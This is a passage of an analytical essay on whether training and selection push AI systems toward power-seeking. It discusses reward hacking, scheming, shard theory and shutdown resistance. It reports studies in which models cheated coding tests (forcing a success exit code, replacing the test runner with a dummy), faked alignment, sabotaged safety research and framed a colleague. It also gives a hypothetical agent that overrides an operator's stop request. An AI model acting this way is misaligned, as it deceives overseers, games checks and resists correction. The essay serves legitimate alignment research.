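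Turner agrees that training selects for high reward, but argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things equally. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans did not come to want that above all else. Turner rejects the appeal to convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. These proofs assume far more exploration than is feasible for a real agent, since an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

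Turner adds that a robot that already cares about putting trash away and understands how training works would avoid pressing its own reward button. Pressing it would reinforce button-pressing, and the robot would end up caring less about trash. Turner says this argument relies on instrumental convergence, because it assumes that agents will protect most goals they might have. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone else from changing its values. The AI would then be seeking power without wanting reward. The objection therefore defeats arguments that derive power-seeking from a desire for reward, but not arguments that an AI would seek power because of some other lasting goal.

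### Planning and learned learning

Turner limited his argument to "model-free" methods, which adjust the policy without giving it a model of the world to plan with. Some systems do plan, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which simulates sequences of moves in a board game and picks moves partly by their estimated chance of winning, the reward used in its training. Critics argue that AlphaZero plainly optimizes reward, and that the more capable AI people worry about will also plan. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer, would seize its reward channel. For systems that combine search with a trained network, he suspects that much depends on how large a part search plays in their decisions. A system that plans can aim at reward, but whether it does depends on how it scores its plans. Humans plan, for example, and many say they would refuse to enter a machine that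 gave them nothing but pleasant experiences.

Another reply is that restricting the argument to model-free methods doesn't protect it, because such a method can produce a policy that itself learns from reward. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a simple network with no inputs learns to pull left. If the experimenter then stops training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left indefinitely, as Turner would predict. But suppose the experimenter uses the same method to train a network with memory, swapping the levers from time to time and giving the network a record of the rewards it has received. After a swap, this network pulls the unrewarded lever a few times and then switches to the rewarded one, even though its parameters stay fixed. Researchers call this meta-learning, and the resulting policy tracks reward and acts to get more of it.

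The example shows that the formula alone doesn't rule out trained policies that pursue reward, but it doesn't show that policies usually will. The second network needed its past rewards as an input and a task in which keeping track of them helped. The example also doesn't test Turner's definition, because the levers offer no task apart from getting the reward. Both sides can accept that policy-gradient training sometimes produces reward-seekers and still disagree about how often.

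### Reward hacking and wanting reward

When language models began to cheat on their training tasks, some people took this as proof that Turner was wrong. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, an AI completes a task in an unintended way, for instance by writing a program that prints the answers the tests expect. In reward optimization, the AI tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner says that nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, which his argument never ruled out. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

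Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. He had assumed that an AI would know nothing about reward early in training, so there would be no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models read about AIs that seek reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously. A system would count against this prediction only if it tampered with its reward signal or deceived whoever assigns the reward, and also chose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.

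Models do reason about how others evaluate them. The safety organization Apollo Research found that such reasoning, which it called "metagaming", increased during training of OpenAI's o3 and newer models, even though the training was aimed at capabilities. When a model writes about getting a high reward, that reasoning alone can't show whether it wants reward for its own sake, seeks it as a means to something else, is using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or is repeating what it has read about AIs.

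### A premise of the selection argument

Turner's central claim is that reward strengthens the behaviour that preceded it, whether or not the system cares about reward. Selection within training is the same process. The lions in Hendrycks's example spread their genes without intending to, and a trash-grabbing pattern can likewise gain influence without representing the reward that strengthens it. Turner's warning does apply to a careless version of the selection argument, which assumes that selecting for survival must produce systems that want to survive, but the selection argument doesn't need that assumption.

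A small calculation shows how this works within training. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the rule for one standard method, the natural policy gradient:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × A)

Suppose a coding model can either solve a problem honestly or take a shortcut that fools the tests. The shortcut earns 0.2 more reward on average, perhaps because it never fails. With a step size of 1, each round of training multiplies the odds of the shortcut by e^0.2, or about 1.22. If the model takes the shortcut 10% of the time at first, the odds are 1 to 9. Twenty rounds multiply them by e^4, or about 54.6, to about 6 to 1, so the model now takes the shortcut about 86% of the time.

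| Shortcut's share at the start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Rounds needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 86% | 11 |
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 23 |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.5% | 47 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

The arithmetic matches the earlier example of the hard-to-replace systems, and here too the result does not depend on what the model wants.

The last row is as important as the first. Multiplying zero by any factor gives zero, so an action with zero probability stays at zero. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) states that this rule "preserves the support of the current policy". Real networks seldom give an action a probability of exactly zero, but an action too rare to occur during a training run brings no reward to learn from. The plain policy gradient favours common actions even more, because it changes an action's parameter in proportion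 to the action's probability times its advantage (*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, 2022). With the numbers above, it would raise the odds of the shortcut by less than 4% in the first round instead of 22%.

Reward can therefore directly strengthen a behaviour only if the policy tries it. If no model ever takes over its developer's servers during training, then however much reward this would have brought, it could arise only by generalization from something that training did strengthen. The table leaves out generalization because it treats each action separately, whereas in a neural network an update to one action also changes how the network responds in other situations.

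### The behavioural selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris try to work out what training selects when patterns inside a model can be as general as motives. They represent training as a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. For a simple coding agent, the graph begins with the agent's actions. These affect how many test cases its code passes and how well the code scores with a reward model, a second network that grades answers, and the two results add up to the reward. Higher reward gives the pattern responsible for the actions more influence in the deployed model. That influence has further consequences, such as more long-term power or, in the standard example, more paperclips.

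Influence here means helping to determine the model's own actions, not having power over people or resources. A habit of closing brackets in code can have a lot of influence. Mallen and Shlegeris also use "motivation" to mean only a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to some result X. They use this definition to predict behaviour and don't claim that a network contains separate parts for beliefs and desires.

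To estimate how strongly training favours a motivation to pursue X, one finds X on the graph and asks whether pursuing it would also increase the pattern's influence. Their principle is that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". However, the correlation has to survive the AI's attempts to bring X about, and a more capable AI may break it. Suppose an AI wants the reward number in its log files to be high. If its best method is to pass more tests, it also raises the actual reward, and training strengthens the motivation. If it becomes capable enough to edit the log files without affecting the reward used in training, training no longer strengthens the motivation.

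Three families of motivation do as well as possible on this graph. Fitness-seekers aim at being selected or at something that closely causes it, such as reward. Schemers aim at a consequence of being selected. A schemer that wants paperclips for decades to come will seek reward during training because it needs to reach deployment with its influence intact. The third family is mixtures of narrower motivations that together produce the same highly rewarded behaviour. The motives that developers intend may do slightly worse. For example, if an AI can sometimes earn more reward by disobeying an instruction, training puts some pressure against a motive to follow instructions.

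Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up to the model, divides the first family further. A reward-seeker wants high reward on the current episode, the stretch of activity for which training gives a shared reward. But policy-gradient training actually strengthens an action according to its return, the rewards that come after it, with later ones counting less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

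Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. An AI could aim at the return on each action instead of at reward on the episode. When a single reward arrives at the end, as is usual for language models, the two aims lead to the same behaviour. They could still differ in how dangerous they are, since a takeover would need many coordinated actions, and an AI that chooses each action only for that action's return has less reason to make it support the others.

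An influence-seeker wants to be the pattern that determines what the deployed AI does, and will give up reward if necessary to do so. Redwood Research describes an "honest test" to distinguish it from a reward-seeker, in which developers credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful in an isolated environment. A reward-seeker takes the offer even if it knows the developers will then not deploy it. An influence-seeker declines, and a schemer has reason to do the same. Developers who keep removing the AIs that take the offer may therefore end up with influence-seekers, schemers, or reward-seekers that no longer believe the offer.

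This supports Turner's claim that selecting for high reward in training need not produce a reward-seeker, because several other motives lead to as much reward. But the claim loses much of its reassurance because training could instead produce a schemer, which seeks long-term power and cares about reward only as a means to it.

### Which motive training produces

Since all three families can earn the highest reward, selection alone does not determine which one training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, where a conclusion depends on both prior probabilities and evidence. In their comparison, reward is the evidence, and the "prior" is everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely to form, including what the model learned from text before reinforcement learning.

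These other influences point in different directions. A single general motive may be simpler to store in a network than many special habits, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are also far more possible long-term goals than forms of fitness-seeking, and nearly any long-term goal could make an AI a schemer. One commenter objected that this comparison proves nothing unless we know which goals a neural network tends to learn. This seems right, because a large number of possible goals could still have a tiny total probability. However, a schemer has to work out each time that reward serves its long-term goal. If this reasoning never changes what it does in training, the network may lose the ability to do it, leaving an AI that simply seeks reward.

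Varied training favors general motives. An AI in an unfamiliar environment may have no habit that fits, but it may be able to work out what will score well. Training then strengthens the motive that led it to do so, and this repeats in the next unfamiliar environment. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, however, one narrow motive for each could be enough. The order of events can also matter, since an AI that tries a cheat early on and loses reward for it may never try a subtler version that would have succeeded. Mallen and Shlegeris admit that their model will predict little if training depends heavily on such accidents.

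### Alike in training, different afterwards

Motives that produce the same behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour later. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known example in which researchers rewarded a video-game agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of to seek the coin, but nobody could have told this from its score while the coin stayed there. Language models raise the same problem. The accompanying paper, Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), points out that a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves identically to one pursuing the intended result as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The team separates the two by training models on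 invented documents that change the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem in a setting simple enough to vary systematically. They trained 108 agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and a small penalty for every other step. Some agents had one target, and others had a second target in a later stage of training. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs.

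Training had never specified how the agents should choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly orderly. In about 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young had held back, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Shape usually affected the agents' choices more than colour did, although both had predicted reward equally well. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences substantially.

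The experiment supports Turner's point about red objects, since reward did not determine which of its correlates the agents would pursue. It also shows that the result need not be arbitrary, because knowing how an agent was trained helped to predict what it would do. The selection argument faces a difficulty because a pattern's success in training is weak evidence of whether it will seek power once conditions change. For example, an agent that wants coins and an agent that runs to the right are equally fit in the original game.

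### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

Language models offer a more worrying example of the same gap. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to code. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the design and repeat it with openly available models at the UK AI Security Institute. The Anthropic team told its models about several cheats, either through hints in the prompt or by training them on invented documents describing the cheats. One cheat ended the program with a success code before any test could run, and another made every comparison between two values come out as equal. The team then trained the models with reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's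 training process, where the cheats worked.

After the models had learned to cheat, the team gave them six tests of misalignment. The models pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users, although nobody had rewarded them for doing any of this.

The institute's reproduction used four models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families and found a weaker and less consistent effect. Olmo models that learned the cheats from documents gave misaligned responses 5.7% to 12.8% of the time, averaged over the six tests. The most misaligned of the runs that used hints averaged 4.0% to 6.4%. A single test accounted for much of the total. In that test, the model was a trading assistant at a firm whose board would expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager broke the rules, and the model could fabricate the violation. Among the Olmo models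 that learned the cheats only from documents, the most misaligned framed a colleague in 65% of attempts, and a second run with the same model and method reached 39%. However, the comparison model, trained the same way but with the cheats disabled, also became somewhat more misaligned.

This test comes close to the kind of power-seeking that the selection argument is about, because framing the manager would have expanded the AI's own role. But training never selected for framing people. If cheating caused the change, the behaviour spread as a side effect of cheating, which did bring reward.

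Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer link between cheating and misalignment. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it eventually cheated nearly 100% of the time, and its misalignment score rose as cheating became more frequent. The score did not rise in the runs where it never learned to cheat, which makes it less likely that reinforcement learning by itself caused the misalignment.

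But cheating does not always have this effect. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b in many coding environments without telling them about any cheats. Both models learned to cheat often. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always signalled success. Yet both models showed almost no misalignment on the six tests from the Anthropic study, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed even before training. In unfamiliar environments, they cheated more than models without this training but tended to give up after their first idea. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks and only a weak general drive to use them.

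Prior knowledge may explain part of the difference. Anthropic reportedly had great trouble getting Claude to discover cheats without documents or hints, which fits the last row of the table above. Documents that present "reward hacking" as a single thing may also lead a model to see it as a character trait, and perhaps to associate the trait with malice, though this is a guess. Yudelson and Ivanov's training may also have been too short or too narrow to bring out a general motive.

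The best evidence that reward alone does not determine what a model learns comes from inoculation prompting, a remedy in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny's models still learned to cheat under such a prompt and received reward for it, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never cheated. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from the method in their models, so it may not work everywhere. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same message beforehand, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating when asked, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in individual runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

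Rewarding the same cheat thus had different effects depending on the text the model had been trained on and its prompt. Predicting power-seeking from selection within training requires knowing both which behaviour earned reward and how that behaviour will generalize. Selection among systems begins later, once a model's tendencies are in place. Those tendencies affect whether people keep the model, regardless of the training process that produced them.

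## Can selection favour power-seeking in systems made of contextual heuristics?

A trained system can have values without a single goal that guides all its decisions. On one influential view, its values are a collection of contextual heuristics, each affecting decisions only in the kinds of situation that formed it. If so, the instrumental argument is much weaker, because such a system may never recognise that power would help it act on its values. Selection can still favour heuristics that keep a system in use, much as evolution gave animals many separate ways of staying alive. But we can't reliably predict what a heuristic will do in a new situation from its past success.

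### How shards form and combine

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed this view in 2022 as a theory of human values, and called the heuristics "shards". CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. Working out which thoughts to strengthen is called credit assignment. The thoughts occurred in particular circumstances, so similar circumstances tend to bring them back. After many such events the person has a friendship shard, which is about friends rather than reward and influences decisions when, say, a free evening comes up.

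Usually several shards are active at once, and each pushes for some plans and against others. Suppose a friend invites a student out the night before an exam, and the student goes with probability e^b / (1 + e^b), where b is the sum of the shards' pushes towards going. Language models turn scores into probabilities in the same way. If friendship contributes +1 and concern about the exam contributes −2, then b is −1 and the student goes out 27% of the time. If the student has forgotten the exam, only friendship is active and the chance rises to 73%. The chance is also 73% if the student remembers the exam but the friend is standing at the door, raising friendship's push to +3. The numbers are invented, but they show how choices can change a great deal while the underlying values stay the same.

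Pope and Turner use shard theory to explain some familiar inconsistencies in how people act. Many people would ruin an expensive suit to save a child drowning in front of them, but would not give the price of the suit to save a child far away. According to the theory, the sight of a child in danger strongly activates heuristics that formed around people in visible distress, and a charity's letter does not.

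Having values does not imply wanting power wherever it would be useful. The instrumental argument implies that the student should want more money and influence, because these would probably help the student keep friends. But the friendship shard formed around jokes and free evenings, so a chance to embezzle from the student union may not activate it. To lead the student to embezzle, an activated shard would also have to favour plans because of their distant consequences, which a simple habit cannot do, and outweigh whatever the student has learned about stealing.

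However, shard theory does not rule out power-seeking. A shard that guides planning can protect its own influence, as when someone who values friendship turns down a job that would leave no time for friends. A system could also come to value power directly. In the discussion of *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, a reader paraphrases Turner as saying that components that are not themselves agents can together give a system an "intrinsic desire" for power. This desire would come from what training had strengthened, rather than from some other goal, as in the instrumental argument.

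### Animals as adaptation-executers

Biology offers the best evidence that selection can produce self-preservation without a general goal of surviving. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. Natural selection cannot adjust an animal's behaviour to the situation it is in. The animal's behaviour is controlled by mechanisms that selection built over many past generations. Some of these mechanisms direct the animal towards goals, but the goals are immediate ones, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. To explain why a person salts her eggs, we should therefore ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how it matched their ancestors' need for salt and their chances of finding any. It is a mistake to ask how salting the eggs increases her fitness.

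An animal's self-preservation is a bundle of this kind. The animal pulls away from pain, avoids steep drops, eats when hungry and freezes at certain sounds, and together these responses keep it alive about as well as a desire to live might. Tooby and Cosmides also explain that selection favours traits that support each other, because traits in the same body share its reproductive fate and whatever helps one to spread tends to help the others. The heuristics inside an AI model similarly share a fate when a company keeps or retires the whole model. But selection had billions of years to coordinate the parts of animals, while AI models have been through very few generations.

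An animal's parts work together only while conditions resemble those that shaped them. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), Tooby and Cosmides discuss a mechanism that prevents incest. People who live closely together in their first few years tend to have little sexual interest in each other later. For most of human history, this kept brothers and sisters apart. But Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups, and these children also grew up with little sexual interest in one another. The mechanism worked as it always had, but now it ruled out suitable partners. Whether this helped or harmed anyone's reproduction does not explain why it happened.

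Tooby and Cosmides warn against treating the "goal" of evolution as the goal of the organism, the same mistake Turner warned against with reward. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, they also suggest that a goal such as having as many offspring as possible is probably impossible to build into any computational system. This stronger claim applies poorly to AI. No ancestral animal could read a description of natural selection, but a language model can read about how developers train and choose models, and its reward in training is a number that a program computes. Selection worked on animals that don't represent being selected as a goal, but this doesn't show that AI systems will also lack that goal.

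### A habit of keeping long jobs running

An AI agent might be trained to run long computing jobs overnight. During training, jobs often break off because a login expires, a disk fills up or a timer shuts down a machine that looks idle. The agent earns reward when a job finishes, so training strengthens whatever gets jobs going again, such as renewing the login, restarting a crashed process or cancelling the timer. After release, an operator who needs the machine for something else interrupts a job halfway through and tells the agent to stop. The agent finishes the current stage first. When the operator ends the process by hand, the agent treats this as a crash and restarts it, and the operator gets the machine back forty minutes late.

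This is power-seeking in the minimal sense, because the agent keeps control of a resource that its operator wants back. Yet nothing in the agent values survival. An agent with the aim of staying in operation might have caused the same delay, but the two would behave differently in other situations:

| Situation | Agent with a habit of keeping jobs running | Agent that aims to stay in operation |
|---|---|---|
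| The operator asks it to stop during a job | Delays | Has reason to delay |
| The operator asks it to stop between jobs | Stops at once | Has reason to delay |
| Another agent can take over and finish the job | Hands the job over | Has reason to refuse |
| The job needs the disk space that holds the agent's only copy | May delete itself | Has strong reason to refuse |

Training could teach the agent to tell a genuine request from a fault, but the incentive may be weak. Suppose that overriding an interruption earns 1 if the interruption is a fault and costs L if it is a genuine request, while giving way earns 0 in both cases. If a share q of interruptions are genuine, an agent that overrides all of them earns on average

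(1 − q) − qL

With q at 2% and L at 1, an agent that overrides every interruption earns an average of 0.96 per interruption. An agent that can tell which requests are genuine earns 0.98, only 0.02 more. An agent that always gives way earns nothing, so overriding everything is better than always giving way as long as L is below 49. So when genuine requests are rare in training, a crude habit can earn nearly all the available reward.

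Selection among systems can strengthen the habit further. If one agent finishes 95% of its overnight jobs and its rival finishes 85%, most customers will prefer the first, and few will ever ask it to stop halfway. So far the delay is what Tooby and Cosmides call a by-product, a trait that gives no advantage itself but comes with one that does. It could become an advantage if operators leave an agent running because it is tedious to stop, and companies then build more of their work around it. But developers who notice the delays can penalize them and, unlike evolution, add the missing cases to the next round of training.

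Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that several leading models sometimes sabotage a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. The cause is disputed. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes such behaviour to unclear instructions rather than a survival drive. Critics answer that avoiding shutdown to protect a task is still instrumental reasoning.

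### New situations

The objection from shards also weakens the selection argument, though at a different step. It undermines the instrumental argument's inference from having values to wanting power, and the selection argument's assumption that a habit that has helped a system persist will do so again. Suppose a company moves the overnight agent to negotiating contracts. Its habit of rescuing interrupted jobs may never activate there, or the agent may respond to a customer's cancellation as it would to a crashed process. As with the video-game agent and its coin, we can't tell from past reward which features of the situation the network was responding to.

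Trained tendencies can spread more or less widely than their origin suggests. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a case of each. Developers train an assistant on its own side of a conversation, not on the user's. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a message in which a user promised it a dice problem if a coin came up heads and a request to plan a mass poisoning if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants of this test, the version of the model from before its assistant training usually gave the result that led to the preferred task about half the time. So a preference learned on the assistant's side had influenced text on the user's side. But when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format,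 it wrote no poem and continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file.

*From Personas to Intentions* describes a similar uncertainty about why a model behaves well. The model may be helpful because it prioritises the user's benefit, or only because signs of monitoring trigger compliance.

Selection among systems continues after training, so it can adapt heuristics to situations that recur in use. Customers repeatedly decide whether to renew a contract, move their data or try a rival product. If a model's heuristics make customers more likely to keep it, for example by storing their records in a form that only it handles well, that model will tend to stay in use. Over many such decisions, selection could produce heuristics that are well suited to keeping customers, even if each one works only in its own setting. There is no comparable history of selection for rare opportunities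 to seize control of a government or a data centre, so predicting behaviour there requires further assumptions about how the heuristics generalize.

### Does varied training produce general motives?

One reply to shard theory is that piecemeal heuristics are only a stage, because a general motive should do better than a growing collection of special ones as training becomes more varied. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this to how language models learn from text. Each passage teaches a model both to reproduce that passage and to rely on patterns that would help predict many others. The general patterns gain more overall because they are useful more often. Suppose each of 1,000 training environments strengthens its own special habit and a shared motive by the same small amount. In the next environment, none of the special habits applies, but the shared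 motive has been strengthened 1,000 times.

Long tasks may add to this pressure. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that a system can probably reach distant targets in a surprising world only if it keeps returning to its target whatever goes wrong. "Wanting" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. If so, training the overnight agent on enough different faults would replace its separate habits for logins, disks and timers with a general tendency to remove obstacles. The agent could then treat an operator's request to stop as another obstacle even when the request didn't look like a familiar fault, which would make this tendency more worrying than the original habit.

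Human development gives the reply some support. People who start with habits of kindness towards those around them sometimes adopt a general principle, such as utilitarianism, and let it overrule those habits. Critics of shard theory say it does little to explain how a collection of shards becomes an agent guided by such a principle.

However, the pressure is weak where developers use only a few kinds of reward, and it cannot strengthen general behaviour that a policy never tries. It also depends on the system's ability to work out which actions will succeed in an unfamiliar environment, which weaker systems often lack. Training usually stops well before behaviour is optimal, so habits that are merely good enough can persist. Habits are also faster, because a system acting on a general motive has to work out what would serve it. But a system can rely on habits in familiar settings and reason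 from a general motive elsewhere, so having quick habits does not prove that it lacks a general motive.

Current models also seem to have motives that depend on context. *The behavioral selection model* mentions a model at Anthropic that tried to cheat the reward in coding tasks but behaved well in ordinary conversation. It also reports that Claude 3 Opus schemed to protect animal welfare in some settings and to avoid long-run harm in others. Claude may have cared about both in every setting but acted on only one in each. Either way, a system can plan strategically without pursuing the same long-term aim in every setting.

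Human evolution is another reason to doubt that variety produces a single motive. Our ancestors lived in many habitats and solved many kinds of problem, and selection gave them the ability to plan, yet people still have many separate and often conflicting concerns. Varied training seems more likely to produce motives of intermediate breadth, such as a tendency to finish whatever task is under way, than a pure bundle of reflexes or one aim that governs everything. A motive of that breadth is enough to make a system delay being stopped in many settings.

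### What pretraining already supplies

A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and some of what looks like a product of selection may come from there. Marks and colleagues argue that predicting text teaches a model to simulate characters, or "personas", including real people, fictional heroes and robots from science fiction. Later training then picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, we can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer. Cheating on a coding task suggests a dishonest character, so training on it may make the Assistant more dishonest in general. If the prompt asked for the cheat, the same answer suggests only a character who follows instructions, which would explain why inoculation prompting can work. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*,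 a shorter account of the theory, compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and a child who plays a bully in a school play.

Personas can explain power-seeking that no reward encouraged. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about hiding a secret goal and let the model complete it. The model gave its goal as making paperclips, the stock example in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training rewarded this. They also cite an experiment by Tice and others in which adding descriptions of malign AI behaviour to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, while descriptions of benign AI made it behave better.

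Imitation of fictional AIs is a serious rival to selection as an explanation of what current models do. If a model resists being switched off because fictional AIs do, neither its reward nor its success with customers had to favour resistance. A model that has taken on the character of a rebellious machine should also show other signs of it, such as resentment or ambition, even in conversations unrelated to long jobs, while the overnight agent would show none. Testing a model before and after reinforcement learning would help to distinguish the two explanations, since resistance that is equally common at both points probably did not come from reward.

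But selection can also act through personas. Marks and colleagues consider the possibility that later training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to present. If developers reward a model for holding users' attention, the mechanism might keep changing the persona until it finds one that the user enjoys. The system as a whole would then pursue attention even though none of its personas wanted it. Such a mechanism could just as well settle on personas that users are reluctant to give up.

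How much of a model's behaviour pretraining explains may change. Anthropic is unsure whether the persona theory fully explains present assistants, and whether it will stay accurate as later training grows. Reinforcement learning can create purposeful behaviour without personas, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without human examples. But Anthropic did not find that the theory had become a worse guide during 2025, although later training expanded considerably that year. For now, power-seeking in a language model is weak evidence of selection unless separate evidence shows that the behaviour earned reward or helped to keep the model in use.

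Pretraining can carry the effects of selection from one generation of systems to the next. New models learn from text about earlier ones, and Marks and colleagues note that previous chatbots already seem to influence the characters that current assistants enact. Training data is likely to contain far more text about a popular assistant than about one withdrawn after a month, so some of the popular assistant's habits may reappear in models that weren't built from it.

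## Does the selection argument need goals after all?

Habits and borrowed personas can help a system stay in use without any overall aim, which is why the objections so far have weakened the selection argument less than the instrumental one. But selected systems without goals may resemble computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine without planning. If the systems plan well enough to overpower people, they have goals, and the objections to the instrumental argument may apply again. Whether the selection argument needs goals depends on the outcome in question. AI systems can persist, become entrenched and leave people with less influence without aiming at any of this. It is much harder to explain how systems without goals could take control from people who are actively trying to keep it.

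### Worms and planners

A computer worm can do a lot of damage, but it can't look for another security hole once its victims close the one it uses. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution, because some spread faster than others but nothing produces new variants. They agree that AI systems could be dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and the copies varied. Even then, adapting over generations is a poor substitute for planning. A planner can reject a bad idea before trying it, whereas selection removes a bad variant only after it fails, and a failed attempt to take control would warn people.

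Hendrycks accepts part of this. He notes that many things that evolve, such as car designs, are not agents, and that evolution becomes worrying when it acts on agents. Radiation from a nuclear accident spreads, but it can't plan how to defeat the people containing it. He thinks AI would be especially hazardous if it intended to act selfishly. So his prediction of selfish behaviour doesn't assume that AI has intent, but his most alarming conclusion does.

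A goal in this sense does not require any feeling. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that an AI could gather resources to make a supply chain more efficient without "wanting" power as a person might.

If a takeover requires goals, the objection from contextual heuristics applies most strongly to the selection argument, because one aim would have to guide behaviour through many unfamiliar steps. The objection from coherence applies only weakly, since procedures much cruder than utility maximization can favour power. Turner's point about reward hardly matters, because many lasting goals other than reward would suffice. Selection might produce such a goal, perhaps through varied training, but proponents would have to show that it does.

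### Harm without intent

Hendrycks's best reply to the comparison with worms is a list of ways AI could spread at people's expense without planning to. An app may keep people watching by removing the controls that let them see less. An AI may help build infrastructure that becomes so complicated that only AI can run it. Another may help researchers develop systems that perform better but are harder to interpret, which weakens human oversight. None of these systems needs to represent its own survival. Hendrycks adds that AI is often only one of several causes, so developers can't easily remove the problem by changing what they train an AI to do.

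Some biological cases suggest a way out of the dilemma, because a parasite that can't plan can exploit a host that can. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, infects a rat's brain and makes the smell of cats attractive. The rat can still find its way around, but now it approaches cats, and a cat that eats it picks up the parasite. Hendrycks describes ideologies in a similar way. Nazism couldn't plan anything itself, but it led people who could plan to produce propaganda and organise armies to wage war on its behalf, although millions of the Germans it was supposed to benefit died as a result.

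Selection can retain an AI that plans nothing itself, because people can plan on its behalf. If a company depends on an AI, engineers, lawyers and lobbyists might work to keep it in service. Their help makes the AI more dangerous than a computer worm, but it lasts only as long as they see a reason to give it.

That limit could weaken if AI systems also became hosts. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that harmful cultural patterns have always depended on people to spread them, so a pattern that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Their early example of a pattern that machines reproduce easily is a volatile, defensive character that called itself Sydney, which Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted in 2023. The conversations users posted online and the news stories that followed became training data for later models, and a few lines of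 prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in unrelated models. Sydney did little harm, and companies usually adjust their products to suppress it, but it spread without having a goal of spreading.

### Substrate-needs convergence

A more ambitious argument, called substrate-needs convergence, concludes that selection would lead to human extinction whatever goals an advanced AI had. Its proponents say that instrumental convergence results from optimization inside a system as it pursues its goals, while substrate-needs convergence results from selection outside the system. This selection acts on everything the system's parts do, including side effects that nobody planned or noticed.

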